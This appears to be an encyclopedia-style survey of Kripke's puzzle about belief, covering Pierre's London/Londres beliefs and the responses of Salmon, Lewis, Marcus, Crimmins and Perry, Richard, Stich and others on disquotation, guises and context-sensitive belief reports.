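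This keeps us from attributing contradictory beliefs to Peter. But until he heard of the politician, his words were good evidence of what he believed about Paderewski, and it would be odd if learning some political history had changed that. Pierre also seems to meet the new condition, since he has one entry for the English name and one for the French, each matching a public word. Tarnowski and Głowacki think their solution also applies to Pierre, but they work it out only for Peter. It would be harder still to apply it to "lapin" and "rabbit", which are clearly different words.

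### No city, and no words

David Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, gives a version in which the names refer to no one. Pierre hears in France that Père Noël brings presents to all the children, and in England that Father Christmas brings presents only to the good ones, so he thinks good children get double shares.

A de re report must be about something that exists, and in the Christmas case there is no such thing. Lewis uses this case to support the stipulation that the reports about London are not de re either. We therefore can't dismiss the puzzle by saying that Pierre merely has opposite beliefs about one object, as Ralph does about Ortcutt. The two Christmas beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, but together they entail that all children are good. Pierre can't infer this, just as he couldn't infer that New York is not pretty.

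McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, argues that the puzzle doesn't need belief either. Pierre reads a French book that deals mainly with Kensington and wants to visit "Londres", then reads an English one about Hackney and wants not to visit "London". He may also *intend* to visit London and intend not to. Intention seems the better example, because people often have conflicting desires without being irrational. Someone might want to see London for its museums and to avoid it because of the crowds. Intending both to go and not to go is normally a sign of confusion about one's own plans, but Pierre's plans make perfect sense to him.

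McGinn also gives versions of the puzzle that don't involve language. Pierre could walk through one district and find the city attractive, then walk through another the next day and find the city unattractive, without realising that it is the same city. He needn't say anything, or even know how to speak. An animal might see a predator and the predator's reflection in water, and take one to be dangerous and the other harmless. McGinn thinks Kripke might well have called his paper "A Puzzle about the Mind".

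An animal can certainly be confused as Pierre is, but it is less clear that its confusion produces the paradox. De re reports of the animal's two beliefs are as harmless as those about Ortcutt. To recreate the paradox, we would need reports that give the animal's thought in the animal's own terms, and it has no words on which to base them.

McGinn would be amazed if Kripke had thought of these extensions and left them out, but Kripke had thought of at least some of them. He says early on that the problem reaches far beyond beliefs expressed with names, and in his last note he discusses the word "I". If Mary Smith doesn't know that she is Mary Smith, she may assent to a sentence with "I" and reject the same sentence with her name in its place. Kripke suggests that the puzzle might extend to words like "I" and to demonstratives such as "this".

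### Quine's rabbits

Rabbits also appear in Quine's best-known example of conflicting translations that all fit the evidence. A linguist studies an unknown language whose speakers say "Gavagai!" when they see a rabbit. The evidence does not settle whether "gavagai" means a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit.

Pierre's uncertainty about "lapin" is more ordinary. He wonders whether lapins and rabbits are different species, and a zoologist could tell him. Kripke thinks Quine overlooked this kind of doubt. Quine was confident that "Gavagai!", taken as a whole sentence, could mean "Lo, a rabbit!". But "gavagai" might name another species in the region that only zoologists can distinguish from rabbits. The same sights would then prompt both sentences, although usually only one would be true.

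The person reporting Pierre's beliefs already knows that lapins are rabbits, so a zoologist could not help the reporter. The difficulty is a problem even for Quine, who was prepared to allow belief reports in a secondary notation for practical purposes. Kripke points out that having several acceptable translations would do little harm in such a notation, but the ordinary rules for reporting beliefs would still lead to contradictions.

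In all these cases, someone still thinks of one thing under two guises without recognising that it is the same thing. (For Father Christmas, the thing is a legend.) The guises needn't differ in information or in name, since Pierre could know exactly the same facts about "London" and "Londres", and Peter uses only one name.

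## Can Pierre hold both beliefs and still be rational?

Kripke refused to call Pierre inconsistent because he thought people with contradictory beliefs are always, in principle, in a position to notice and correct them. The philosopher Robert Brandom calls this assumption the transparency of inconsistency, according to *Disquotation and Proper Names*. But Pierre can't notice anything wrong, however hard he thinks. This leaves three answers, each of which has defenders: rational people can overlook contradictions of this kind, Pierre's beliefs don't really contradict each other, or he lacks at least one of them.

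### Agreeing under a guise

Nathan Salmon says that Pierre has both beliefs and that they are contradictory. Salmon thinks this follows almost from what the words mean. A normal French speaker correctly takes "Londres est jolie" to express that London is pretty, and someone who sincerely assents to a sentence does so because they believe what they take it to express. Pierre is a normal speaker and assents sincerely, so he believes that London is pretty. By the same reasoning, his sincere assent to the English sentence "London is not pretty" means that he also believes London is not pretty. A critic could object that this definition of sincerity already contains the belief it is supposed to establish, but the critic would then have to say that Pierre misunderstands his own French or doesn't mean what he says, and Kripke's story rules out both.

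To explain how a rational person can believe a proposition and its negation, Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, analyses belief using a relation between a believer, a proposition and a guise, which he calls BEL. "BEL(x, p, g)" means that x inwardly agrees to the proposition p when taking it in the way g. (A guise here is a way of taking a whole proposition, rather than a way of thinking of a single thing such as a city.) In the notation that Salmón uses, x believes p if and only if:

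∃g [x grasps p by means of g & BEL(x, p, g)]

The symbol "∃g" means "there is at least one guise g such that". A person *withholds* belief from p if there is at least one guise under which they grasp p and don't agree to it:

∃g [x grasps p by means of g & ~BEL(x, p, g)]

The two formulas can both be true of the same person, because the guise may differ between them. Pierre agrees to the proposition that London is pretty when he grasps it in the way the French sentence presents it. When he grasps it in the way the English sentence presents it, he withholds belief and agrees to the negation instead. But he can't both believe the proposition and not believe it, because not believing it would mean that there is no guise under which he agrees to it.

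Similarly, a person suspends judgement about p if, under some guise, they agree neither to p nor, under the matching guise, to its negation. The cautious Pierre, who says in English that he has no opinion about London, therefore believes that London is pretty and also suspends judgement about whether it is. We can report this without contradicting ourselves once we drop the strengthened disquotation principle.

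That leaves Kripke's objection to taking Pierre at his word in both languages. Salmon reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Pierre can see by logic alone that the propositions that London is pretty and that London is not pretty contradict each other.
2. If he believes them both, he is in a position to notice that he does.
3. So if he believes them both, he is in a position to see that he believes them and that they are contradictory.
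4. But until he learns that London is Londres, he can't see that these propositions are *at once* believed by him and contradictory.
5. So he doesn't believe them both.

Salmon accepts the premises of the argument that Pierre is irrational but denies that the conclusion follows. Pierre sees that the two propositions contradict each other when both are put to him in English, and he sees that he believes both when he considers one of them in French. He doesn't realise that they are the same two propositions in each case. Quine's Ralph is in a similar position with Ortcutt.

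The reply that anyone who knows two things about something can put them together relies on the principle that people who believe something, know what trivially follows from it and have time to think will either draw the conclusion or give up the belief. Salmon rejects that principle, and his counterexample is Pierre himself, who can't infer that New York is not pretty. Salmon suggests a more careful principle about sentences, that if a rational person accepts one sentence and a second follows from it by its form alone, the person would be justified in accepting the second. "New York is not pretty" does not follow by form alone from "If New York is pretty, Londres is pretty" and "London is not pretty", because those two sentences contain different names for the city.

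This seems a fair account of what logic can demand of anyone, although Salmon says it needs further weakening for Peter, who takes a single sentence about Paderewski in two ways. The guises are more of a worry. Salmon stipulates that a fully rational person with conflicting attitudes to one proposition must be taking it in two ways, and he admits that his account of guises is too vague to be a developed theory. Without some other way to tell when there are two guises, we could excuse any contradiction by supposing there were. With Pierre this is easy, because he will tell us that London and Londres are different cities. But when someone praises a colleague's honesty in one conversation and denies it in the next, we can't conclude that there were two guises just because we would like to think well of the speaker.

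Sean Crawford has tried to do without guises. He proposes that to withhold belief from p is to believe that one doesn't believe p. This fits Pierre, who says in English that he doesn't think London is pretty. Salmón answers with the case of a man who sees his own reflection in a wall-sized mirror, takes it for a stranger and decides that the stranger doesn't believe p. The man then believes, of himself, that he doesn't believe p, but he may never have doubted p. To exclude this case, Crawford would have to require that people think of themselves *as* themselves, and that looks like a guise.

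### What Jones turns out to believe

If belief requires agreement under only one guise, names for the same person can be substituted for each other in belief reports. Jones agrees that Cicero was bald, and for a Millian this is the proposition that Tully was bald, so Jones believes that Tully was bald. He will still deny it if asked, and he still puts back the book by Tully. Lois Lane likewise believes that Clark Kent is Superman, because she agrees that Superman is Superman. She also believes that Superman is not Superman, because she agrees that Clark Kent is not Superman.

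Salmon accepts all of this and tries to explain why hardly anyone else does. People may confuse what Lois believes about Superman with what she believes about the sentence "Clark Kent is Superman", which she doesn't realise is true. They may also see her reject the sentence and conclude that she doesn't believe what it expresses, when she is only withholding belief. Most importantly, when someone has taken one person for two, we choose a name in our report to convey the guise under which they agree. Salmon thinks this information is not part of what the report means, though speakers naturally assume that it is. He compares the report to "Jane became pregnant and she got married", which usually conveys that the pregnancy came first. Some people would call that sentence false if the wedding came first, but strictly it means only that both things happened.

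He argues that the guise is not part of the meaning of a belief report. Suppose Floyd claims that Superman is mild-mannered, and Lois believes anything Floyd says about Superman. It follows that Lois believes that Superman is mild-mannered. It would not follow if the report also stated how she takes the proposition, because we know only which propositions she accepts.

Salmon (1990) adds a thought experiment in *A Millian Heir Rejects the Wages of Sinn*. A committee with authority over English introduces "Schmesperus" for the first heavenly body visible at dusk and "Schmosphorus" for the last one visible at dawn. It decrees that each name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses, and all speakers agree to follow this rule. Both names refer to Venus, but Jones doesn't know that. Salmon predicts that even astronomers, who do know, would be inclined to say that Jones believes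 that Schmesperus appears in the evening but doesn't believe that Schmosphorus does. People would therefore resist substituting one name for the other in belief reports even where the rules allow it, so their resistance doesn't prove that such substitution is invalid in English.

The thought experiment weakens the evidence against Salmon. But if the astronomers went on talking this way, we might well conclude that the decree had failed, since a word's meaning depends on how people use it as well as on what they have agreed to. Gray's example of Zimmerman is also a problem for Salmon, because it is much harder to hear that report as true than to hear the sentence about Jane as leaving the order open. Other philosophers let the truth of such a report vary with the context in which someone makes it. Salmon can explain why Pierre is blameless, but only by saying that nearly all speakers make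 a mistake that they find very hard to stop making.

### A beautiful Bristol

Lewis also thinks that both reports about Pierre are true. But he agrees with Kripke that Pierre's beliefs are consistent, so he has to reject a natural account of what the reports mean. It has three parts:

- "Pierre believes that London is pretty" attributes to Pierre a belief whose object is the proposition that "London is pretty" expresses.
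- This proposition holds at exactly those possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which London is pretty.
- Beliefs are inconsistent if there is no possible world in which their objects are true together.

There is no possible world in which London is both pretty and not pretty, so this analysis makes Pierre inconsistent. If he is consistent, at least one part of the analysis is wrong.

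Lewis finds the faulty part by considering only the belief that London is pretty. He imagines a world much like ours, except that the people of Bristol recently made their city beautiful and renamed it after Sir Ogdred Londer. The French called it "Londres" and praised it accurately, and Pierre, hearing them, came to assent to "Londres est jolie". Meanwhile, London decayed until only slums remained, and Pierre heard nothing about it until he was taken there. From Pierre's side, everything happened as in the original story. If we showed him all of this world and told him it was the real one, nothing would surprise him, except perhaps that all his beliefs were true.

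In the Bristol world all of Pierre's beliefs are true, but London is ugly. So the proposition that London is pretty can't be the object of any of his beliefs. Lewis concludes that the first part of the analysis is wrong, because the words after "that" do not give the object of Pierre's belief. To believe that proposition, Pierre would have to know London's essence, which is whatever belongs to London, and to nothing else, in every possible world. But he knows of a city he heard about in France and a city he lives in, and for all he knows, neither has London's essence.

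One objection is that the Bristol world does not fit Pierre's beliefs, because he believes that London is pretty, and in that world it is not. Lewis replies by asking whether we are describing only what is in Pierre's head or also his relations to things outside it. If we are also describing those relations, we have no reason to expect a good logician to notice every contradiction, for why should logical acumen help Pierre "if the trouble lies partly outside?" If we are describing only what is in his head, the Bristol world does fit. The Pierre of that world has exactly the same things in his head but does not believe that London is pretty, since he heard only about Bristol.

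This reply also shows that Salmon and Lewis disagree less about rationality than they seem to. For Salmon, which propositions Pierre believes depends partly on which city his words are connected with, and he can't work that out by logic. For Lewis, the objects of belief belong to Pierre's inner state, so Pierre could in principle detect a contradiction among them, but there isn't one. So neither expects Pierre to discover by logic that London is Londres. They disagree about whether the words "London is pretty", in a report of Pierre's belief, specify what he believes.

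Lewis's argument is more vulnerable here. *Lewis's puzzle about singular belief-attribution* (1987) objects that if facts outside the head can help determine what Pierre believes, Lewis has simply assumed that the Bristol world fits Pierre's beliefs. It adds that if only facts inside the head count, Pierre lacks the kind of belief that Lewis's argument requires, such as a belief about "the city that he identifies as London".

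Lewis also considers the objection that "believes that" and "believes the proposition that" mean the same. Perhaps they do, he says, but then "believes the proposition that London is pretty" can't mean "has a belief whose object is the proposition expressed by 'London is pretty'". McGlone, in *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, thinks this correctly answers the objection as Lewis states it. But he argues that a slightly different version gives us a significant reason to doubt Lewis's view, and that neither Lewis nor Robert Stalnaker, who defends a similar view, has answered it persuasively. A seemingly simple inference shows why there might be trouble. If Pierre believes that London is pretty, and it is true that London is pretty, then surely he believes something true, namely that London is pretty. This inference treats the words after "that" as standing for the same thing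 in both places. But according to Lewis, what Pierre believes is not the proposition that these words express on their own.

Lewis doesn't say what the words after "that" do instead. He admits he has no solution to the puzzle, partly because some of the ideas he might have used were Stalnaker's. But he shows that Pierre's view of the world could have been true in every detail, which is good evidence that Pierre is reasoning correctly.

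### Believing the impossible

The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, who had revived the Millian view of names in 1961, blamed the disquotation principle. *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality* (Olsson 2015) describes the proposal she made twenty years later. She suggested that we can believe only what *could* be so, just as we can know only what is so. Assent to a sentence therefore shows belief only if it expresses something possible. Pierre would assent to the mixed sentence "Londres is pretty and London is not". On the Millian view this sentence can't be true, so Marcus says that he assents to it without believing it, and that for the same reason nobody has ever believed that Hesperus is not Phosphorus.

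Marcus reported that if she discovered that Tully was Cicero, she would say she had been wrong to claim she ever believed them to be different, not that she had changed her mind. Olsson doubts that many people share this intuition. It is more natural to say that we had a false belief and have corrected it. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, points out that anyone who talks as Marcus did would also say that they *thought* they had the belief. But if nobody can believe the impossible, and it was impossible for them to have the belief, then they couldn't have thought they had it either.

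The proposal also conflicts with much of what people ordinarily say. It would imply that a student who claims to have found a counterexample to a proven theorem does not believe the claim, even after working on it for many nights. Brown argues in *Believing the impossible* (1991) that if Marcus's defence of her view succeeded, we would have to reject many ordinary belief reports, though he thinks there is something correct and important in it.

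Marcus's better argument is about action. She thought that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so, given one's needs and wants, and that a rational person's words, choices and actions should fit together. Someone who really believed that a city was pretty and not pretty would presumably behave very strangely, and Pierre doesn't. Richard replies with a version of the fable about a dog that carries a piece of meat across a stream and sees its reflection. Richard's dog puts the meat down on the plank so that it can fetch the piece in the water and carry off both. The plan is impossible because there is only one piece of meat, but the dog's behaviour makes sense because it felt the meat in its mouth, saw it in the water, and took it for two pieces. How a believer acts depends on how it is in contact with a thing, as well as on which thing it is. If that is right, Pierre's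 sensible behaviour is no evidence that he doesn't believe the impossible. Marcus herself became less sure. According to Richard, in her last paper on the subject, *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing*, she presented the ban on impossible beliefs as a change to our concept of belief and no longer as a description of it.

Even if we accept the ban, Marcus's amended principle still attributes to Pierre both the belief that London is pretty and the belief that it is not, since each could be true on its own. She allowed this, and denied only that he believes London is both pretty and not pretty. Olsson finds it almost as baffling that a perfectly rational person could have two beliefs that can't both be true. He suggests a stronger rule, that there must be a possible world where everything a person believes is true. Pierre would then have at most one of the beliefs, but we would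 have to say which one, and Kripke's comparisons with Marie and with the neighbours make it equally hard to deny him either.

Marcus didn't need the stronger rule, because she cared about whether a person's behaviour fits together, not whether all of their beliefs could be true. But Pierre behaves just as sensibly after he joins his two opinions with "and", so it is hard to see why she should allow the separate beliefs and forbid the joint one. Salmon makes a better distinction. He thinks Pierre believes that London is pretty and London is not pretty, but doesn't believe that London has the property of *being both pretty and not pretty*, because to believe that he would have to think of it as one city.

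### Jumping to conclusions

Goldstein (2009), in *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, thinks that Pierre is at fault for judging a whole city by some pictures or a few shabby streets. Pierre should have considered that, as most visitors to London know, some parts of the city are beautiful and others aren't. Goldstein accepts that people who have contradictory beliefs because they haven't worked out what follows from them are not irrational, but he says that Pierre isn't like them. When someone explains the deduction to them, they give up the belief that conflicts with the others. If Pierre learned that London is Londres, he would have no reason to keep one of his beliefs rather than the other, since his evidence for each is about equally strong. Goldstein imagines that he would smile at his own impetuousness.

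Goldstein agrees with Kripke that Pierre is as entitled to his English belief as his neighbours are to theirs, and concludes that the neighbours should be more careful too.

This is sensible advice about cities, but the puzzle doesn't depend on rashness. Kripke's cautious Pierre follows this advice in English, and his case is still puzzling. Careful people also have false beliefs. Suppose a misprint in a reliable French encyclopedia led Pierre to believe that Londres has no underground railway, and he now takes the London Underground to work. Neither of his beliefs is rash, but he still can't see that they conflict. Goldstein could reply that nobody should trust an encyclopedia without checking it, but then people would be entitled to very few beliefs.

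*Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* faults the people who report Pierre's beliefs. It argues that they have no principled justification for attributing either belief to him, and some reason to think he has neither. This view avoids the contradiction, but Kripke objects to disregarding what Pierre says in both languages.

### Beliefs that are not pooled

Another way to excuse contradictions is to say that people keep their beliefs in separate groups and use only some of them at a time. Lewis developed this idea in 1982 from a mistake of his own. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he used different ones in different situations and never used all of them at once. Stalnaker similarly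 allows that a person can be in several belief states, each consistent, without having combined them. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a mind by listing which information is available to it for which tasks. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", but know immediately, if asked, that "dreamt" is a word.

It seems natural to describe Pierre as having two bodies of beliefs, one from France, in which London is pretty, and another from England, in which it is not. Each is consistent, and he can't infer that New York is not pretty because the two premises he would need are in different bodies.

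But Pierre has no trouble bringing his beliefs together. He can compare the two cities, regret having left one for the other, and infer from his opinions of them that they must be different places. When Lewis thought about the street, the railway and the angle between them together, simple geometry showed him that he had made a mistake, whereas Pierre can think about London and Londres together for as long as he likes and find nothing wrong. To explain this, we need to say that he thinks of the city in two ways, and separate bodies of belief then add little to the explanation. They are better suited to explaining people who could find the contradiction by thinking but haven't yet done so.

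The comparison with Nassau Street suggests that we can reasonably expect people to combine their beliefs when it matters, and to give one up if they then see a conflict. Lewis failed to do this for a while, though only in a way that everyone does, whereas Pierre has already done it.

Telling Pierre that he has contradicted himself somewhere might not help him much either. In Crimmins's *I Falsely Believe That P*, Gonzales tells a friend that the friend also knows him under another guise, without realising it, and under that guise thinks he is an idiot. The friend knows that Gonzales is clever and believes him. He now accepts that he has a false belief about Gonzales, but he doesn't know which belief to revise.

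*Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) defends the view that people can rationally believe inconsistent statements as long as they don't know the statements are inconsistent. Pierre would clearly count as rational under that rule, but it isn't obvious what the rule implies about the friend, who knows that two of his opinions conflict and can identify only one of them. It would be unreasonable to ask him to stop thinking badly of everyone he considers an idiot, so he has to find out which of them is Gonzales.

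## Does the right answer depend on who is reporting, and why?

Salmon's theory gives the same answer to everyone who asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, but people usually have a reason for asking.

It seems that someone who knows Pierre's whole story could give opposite answers to two people and be right both times. Suppose an old friend in Paris, who doesn't know where Pierre lives now, is thinking of giving him a weekend in "Londres" and asks whether he would enjoy it. The person might reply, "Yes, he believes that London is pretty," though this doesn't settle whether Pierre would enjoy the weekend once he got there. A London neighbour then asks the same person whether Pierre likes the town, and hears, "No, he doesn't believe that London is pretty."

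Jones (2008), in *How we ascribe beliefs to others*, describes a similar pair of conversations, in which two reporters agree about everything Pierre would say, do or feel. One reporter is talking to a neighbour who has noticed that Pierre looks glum whenever he steps outside, and who wonders whether he will stay. This reporter says that Pierre doesn't think London is pretty. The other is talking to the designer of the brochure that Pierre saw in Paris, who needs to know whether to take new photographs of Buckingham Palace, and says that Pierre does think London is pretty. If both answers are correct, as Jones thinks, the facts about Pierre don't by themselves settle whether the sentence "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true.

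Salmon has to say that the neighbour gets a false answer, since he holds that agreeing to a proposition under one guise is enough for believing it. *Contextualists* say that both answers are true because the sentence expresses different claims in the two conversations, though they disagree among themselves about why the claims differ.

### Referring to a notion without a word for it

Mark Crimmins and John Perry's *The Prince and the Phone Booth* (1989) begins with an example from Mark Twain's *The Prince and the Pauper*. Miles Hendon, a penniless nobleman, meets Prince Edward dressed in rags and doesn't bow. A reader would naturally explain this by saying that Miles didn't believe that *he*, the boy in front of him, was of royal blood. The same reader would say that Miles, like everyone else in England, believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood. Crimmins and Perry want both reports to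 be true, although they hold that "he" and "Edward Tudor" each contribute only Edward to the proposition.

In their theory, a belief is a particular thing in one person's mind, like a headache. It contains *notions*, which stand for things in the world. A notion is a guise that belongs to one person, who forms it on some occasion and uses it to keep track of something. Miles formed one notion of Edward when he heard about the newborn prince and another when he saw a mob attacking a ragged boy. Pierre likewise has two notions of London, which would be distinct even if every description he could give were the same for both.

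Crimmins and Perry think that someone who reports a belief usually refers to one of the believer's notions without using a word for it. They compare this to talk about the weather. Rain falls at a place as well as a time, but people say "It's raining" without naming the place. Someone on the phone to a friend in Kansas City may say it about Kansas City. With one name in the words after "that", and leaving out some detail, a report about a notion n is true if and only if:

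∃b [B(a, b, t) & Content(b, t) = p & Responsible(n, r, b)]

This means that the believer a has, at time t, a belief b whose content is the proposition p, and that the notion n in b determines what fills the place r in p. For Pierre, p is the proposition that London is pretty, and London fills r.

The Paris friend's question is about the notion that Pierre formed from stories in France. One of his beliefs contains this notion and has the content that London is pretty, so "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true in that conversation. The neighbour's question is about the notion Pierre uses for the place where he lives. None of his beliefs containing that notion has the content that London is pretty, so the same sentence is false in this conversation, and "Pierre believes that London is not pretty" is true. The reporter can consistently answer "yes" to the friend and "no" to the neighbour,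 just as someone can consistently say that it is raining in Kansas City and not raining in Berkeley.

The reporter can pick out Pierre's notion by something connected with it, such as the stories that led to it or the glum looks it helps to explain. The reporter doesn't have to grasp Pierre's way of thinking from the inside, as some versions of the Fregean view seem to require. Sometimes the reporter may have no particular notion in mind and claim only that Pierre has a belief involving *some* notion relevant to the conversation. Crimmins and Perry suspect that reports about Pierre are often of this second kind, or somewhere between the two, but either reading avoids the contradiction.

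They reject both disquotation and translation as general principles, because both assume that a belief *sentence* is true or false regardless of the occasion on which it is used. Even the inference from "Pierre believes that London is pretty" to the same sentence can fail if the conversation shifts to another of Pierre's notions of London between the two uses.

A small change in wording can also change which notion the report is about. In an example from Mark Richard, a man sees from his window that a steamroller is heading for a woman in a phone booth. He waves frantically. He is also talking to her on the phone, but he doesn't realise that she is the woman he can see, and he doesn't warn her over the phone. Crimmins and Perry think "I believe you are in danger" would be false if he said it into the phone, because his words would direct attention to the notion connected with his use of "you".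 But if the woman, amused by someone waving at her, says, "The man watching me believes that I'm in danger," and he echoes her with "The man watching you believes you are in danger", he says something true about himself. The speaker, the believer and the proposition are the same in his two sentences, but the second is about the notion that explains the waving.

Several philosophers, including Clapp, have criticised the theory. One objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that whatever a sentence expresses should come from some part of the sentence. "Believes" seems to connect only a believer and a proposition, and nothing in a belief report stands for a notion. Without some restriction of this kind, it is hard to separate what a sentence expresses from what a speaker conveys with it. In the right setting, a speaker could use "2 + 2 = 4" to let someone know that she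 is going to the shop, even though the sentence doesn't express that.

Crimmins and Perry can answer that their theory limits what can be part of a report's content. A belief report requires a notion, just as a weather report requires a place, while a statement of arithmetic requires neither. The comparison isn't perfect, because we can name the missing place with "in Kansas City", but English has no such handy phrase for one of Pierre's notions. They reply that we seldom need one because it is nearly always obvious which notion a speaker means. When it isn't, we say something like "the London he heard about in France".

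### Translating Pierre's words for the occasion

Mark Richard's own theory, from his 1990 book *Propositional Attitudes*, avoids this objection by making the verb "believes" sensitive to context, so it needs no unspoken reference to a notion. He treats a report as a translation whose words must represent one of the believer's thoughts. What counts as a good translation depends on the conversation.

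Jones explains the theory with Richard's example of Odile, who accepts the sentence "Twain is dead" but points at a picture of Mark Twain and says she would like to meet him. Mutt and Jeff know all this. When someone wants to know whether Odile would put Twain on a list of dead Americans, Mutt says that she believes Twain is dead. When someone else is puzzled by her wish to meet the man in the picture, Jeff says that she doesn't believe Twain is dead. In Mutt's conversation, "Twain" has to represent the name "Twain" in Odile's thought, but in Jeff's it can't, and she has no other thought that would make it true to say that she believes Twain is dead.

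Similarly, when talking to the Paris friend, the reporter can use "London" to represent Pierre's "Londres". When talking to the neighbour, the reporter can use it to represent only the name that Pierre uses for his surroundings. So "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true in the first conversation and false in the second. This account is more flexible than the ban on translating "Londres", because the reporter can still translate it whenever the purpose of the conversation allows. Whether we can report Marie's belief now also doesn't depend on what happens to her later.

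The theory can also explain why "Pierre believes that London is pretty and that London is not pretty" sounds wrong. A listener would naturally apply one standard of translation to the whole sentence, but Pierre doesn't hold both opinions under the same name. Salmon has to call the sentence true, and Jones objects that hardly anyone would say it about Pierre.

A serious problem arises when the reporter is confused too. Suppose Pierre goes by an English name in London, and a reporter thinks the Frenchman and the Londoner are two people. The reporter intends "London" to represent one name when describing the Frenchman's beliefs and a different name when describing the Londoner's. Both rules apply to the same man, so no translation can satisfy them. Richard's original definition then makes every report about him that uses "London" false, even "Pierre believes that London is London". Richard replied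 that a report is true in such a case if it is true on every way of resolving the conflict, but the philosopher Michael Nelson argues that this still makes some apparently true reports false.

Jones thinks the theory also requires reporters to know too much about the believer's words. He borrows an example from Jennifer Saul. Alice has just heard in a philosophy class that the Babylonian king Hammurabi believed that Hesperus appeared in the evening. She repeats this, mistakenly assuming that he used the name "Hesperus". If her intentions determine what would make her report true, her word "Hesperus" has to represent a name that Hammurabi never used, and the report is false. But it seems true, and many of our reports are like Alice's. Pierre's neighbour, for example, may have seen his face every morning without ever hearing him mention London by name.

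### Similar enough for the purpose

A theory that compares states of mind instead of words has less trouble with the silent Pierre. Stephen Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, suggests that saying what someone believes is a small performance. A reporter who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" utters the last four words without asserting them. The reporter is claiming that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would typically produce those words if the reporter said them sincerely.

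How similar two things are depends on what we are interested in. People asked whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or Cuba would choose Canada if they had been discussing climate and Cuba if they had been discussing politics. In one of Stich's examples, the producers of a quiz show want to prevent little Alice from winning the grand prize. One suggests asking her what E equals in Einstein's equation. The other objects that she knows E = mc², because she can repeat it. If the story were about solving a physics problem, we would say she doesn't know or believe it.

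Stich distinguishes three ways beliefs can be similar. The most basic is similarity in how they interact with what the believer perceives, thinks and does. Beliefs can also be similar in the other beliefs that surround them and in what they refer to.

The account applies easily to Pierre. A reporter who knows that London is Londres and thinks it pretty has a single belief that would make the reporter both glad of a trip there and pleased with the streets on arrival. Pierre's French belief would make him glad of the trip, but he doesn't connect it with the streets he sees every day. The Paris friend cares about how Pierre would feel about the trip, so his state is similar enough for the friend to say that he believes that London is pretty. The neighbour cares about how he reacts to the streets, so it isn't similar enough for the neighbour to say this. Similarity of reference doesn't distinguish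 the two cases, because both of Pierre's beliefs are about the same city.

Stich thinks there may be no exact point at which one belief stops being similar enough to another. When a woman slowly loses her memory and stops believing that President McKinley was assassinated, he thinks it would be a mistake to look for the moment of change. We can say precisely how Pierre's French belief resembles the reporter's and how it differs, so his isn't a borderline case of that sort. It is more like the Soviet Union example, because we can't say whether the two beliefs are similar until someone specifies in what respect.

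### Two other ways to loosen disquotation

McMichael (1987), in *Kripke's Puzzle and Belief 'Under' a Name*, distinguishes de re reports from reports of belief *sub nomine*, or "under a name". He considers this distinction better suited to the puzzle than the usual one between de re and de dicto, because it assumes less about propositions. In our two conversations, we could use it to tell the friend what Pierre believes under "Londres" and the neighbour what he believes under "London". But Peter holds opposite opinions of Paderewski under one name, so to separate them we would also need to distinguish two uses of that name.

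*Disquotation and Proper Names*, by Hilla Jacobson-Horowitz, explains that Robert Brandom finds two ideas in the disquotation principle and accepts only one. He agrees that what people sincerely say is the best evidence of what they believe, but denies that a reporter may always use the speaker's own words to report it. Nobody would report a belief expressed with "I" or "it" by repeating the pronoun, and Brandom thinks that names can work like "it". Each use of a name gets its reference from earlier uses, in a chain that goes back to the bearer. Pierre's "Londres" continues one chain and his "London" another, and he can't tell by logic that both lead to the same city. On this view, a reporter who uses "London" with both the friend and the neighbour can't assume that it reports the same belief of Pierre's each time.

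Jacobson-Horowitz objects that the chains explain only why Pierre doesn't know that London is Londres, and his ignorance was already part of Kripke's story. The reporter does know it, so Pierre's ignorance doesn't explain why the reporter can't use Pierre's words to report his beliefs. The failure of disquotation is also hard to limit to puzzling cases, because each of Peter's remarks about Paderewski is ordinary by itself. If disquotation fails for those remarks, Jacobson-Horowitz argues, it must fail for every remark that contains a name.

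Jacobson-Horowitz accepts this result and explains it by the purpose of names, which is to pick out people and places. We usually don't care how a speaker thinks of the bearer. A report that uses a name therefore identifies the city Pierre has an opinion about, but doesn't give the full content of his thought. Both reports about him can then be correct without showing any contradiction in his mind. This account would suit a listener who only wants to know which city Pierre is talking about, but the friend and the neighbour both know that and still need different answers.

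### Keeping changes of context under control

If the truth of a belief report can change with the conversation, it may seem too easy to excuse any contradiction by saying that the context changed. In *Perspectivism*, Goodman and Lederman (2020) think that if "knows" and "believes" could vary without limit, it would also be pointless to ask philosophical questions such as whether knowing something requires believing it.

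Their own theory combines the Millian view with a simplified model in which people think in mental sentences. Each conversation supplies a *perspective*, a set of these sentences. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true if Pierre believes a sentence in the set that means that London is pretty. In the conversation with the Paris friend, the set includes the mental sentence that Pierre would voice as "Londres est jolie". In the conversation with the neighbour, it includes only sentences connected with the city as Pierre knows it from living there, and he believes none of these that mean that London is pretty.

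The perspective can change in the middle of a sentence. "Nour is sitting now, and Nour is not sitting now" can be true if Nour stands up while someone is saying it, but nobody would take this as a counterexample to the law of non-contradiction. To test a general principle, we have to keep the context fixed. Goodman and Lederman call a principle good if every instance of it is true in every fixed context. They show that "If someone knows that p, they believe that p" is good provided that people believe every mental sentence they know. Whatever perspective we choose, the mental sentence that makes the report of knowledge true also makes the report of belief true.

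They prove similar results for many more complicated principles, though these need limits on which perspectives a conversation can supply. Together, these limits rule out theories on which propositions are identical whenever they are true in the same possible worlds, and they fit badly with a natural picture of how speakers and hearers settle on an interpretation. Still, the results remove much of the worry that contextualism would make it impossible to say anything general about belief.

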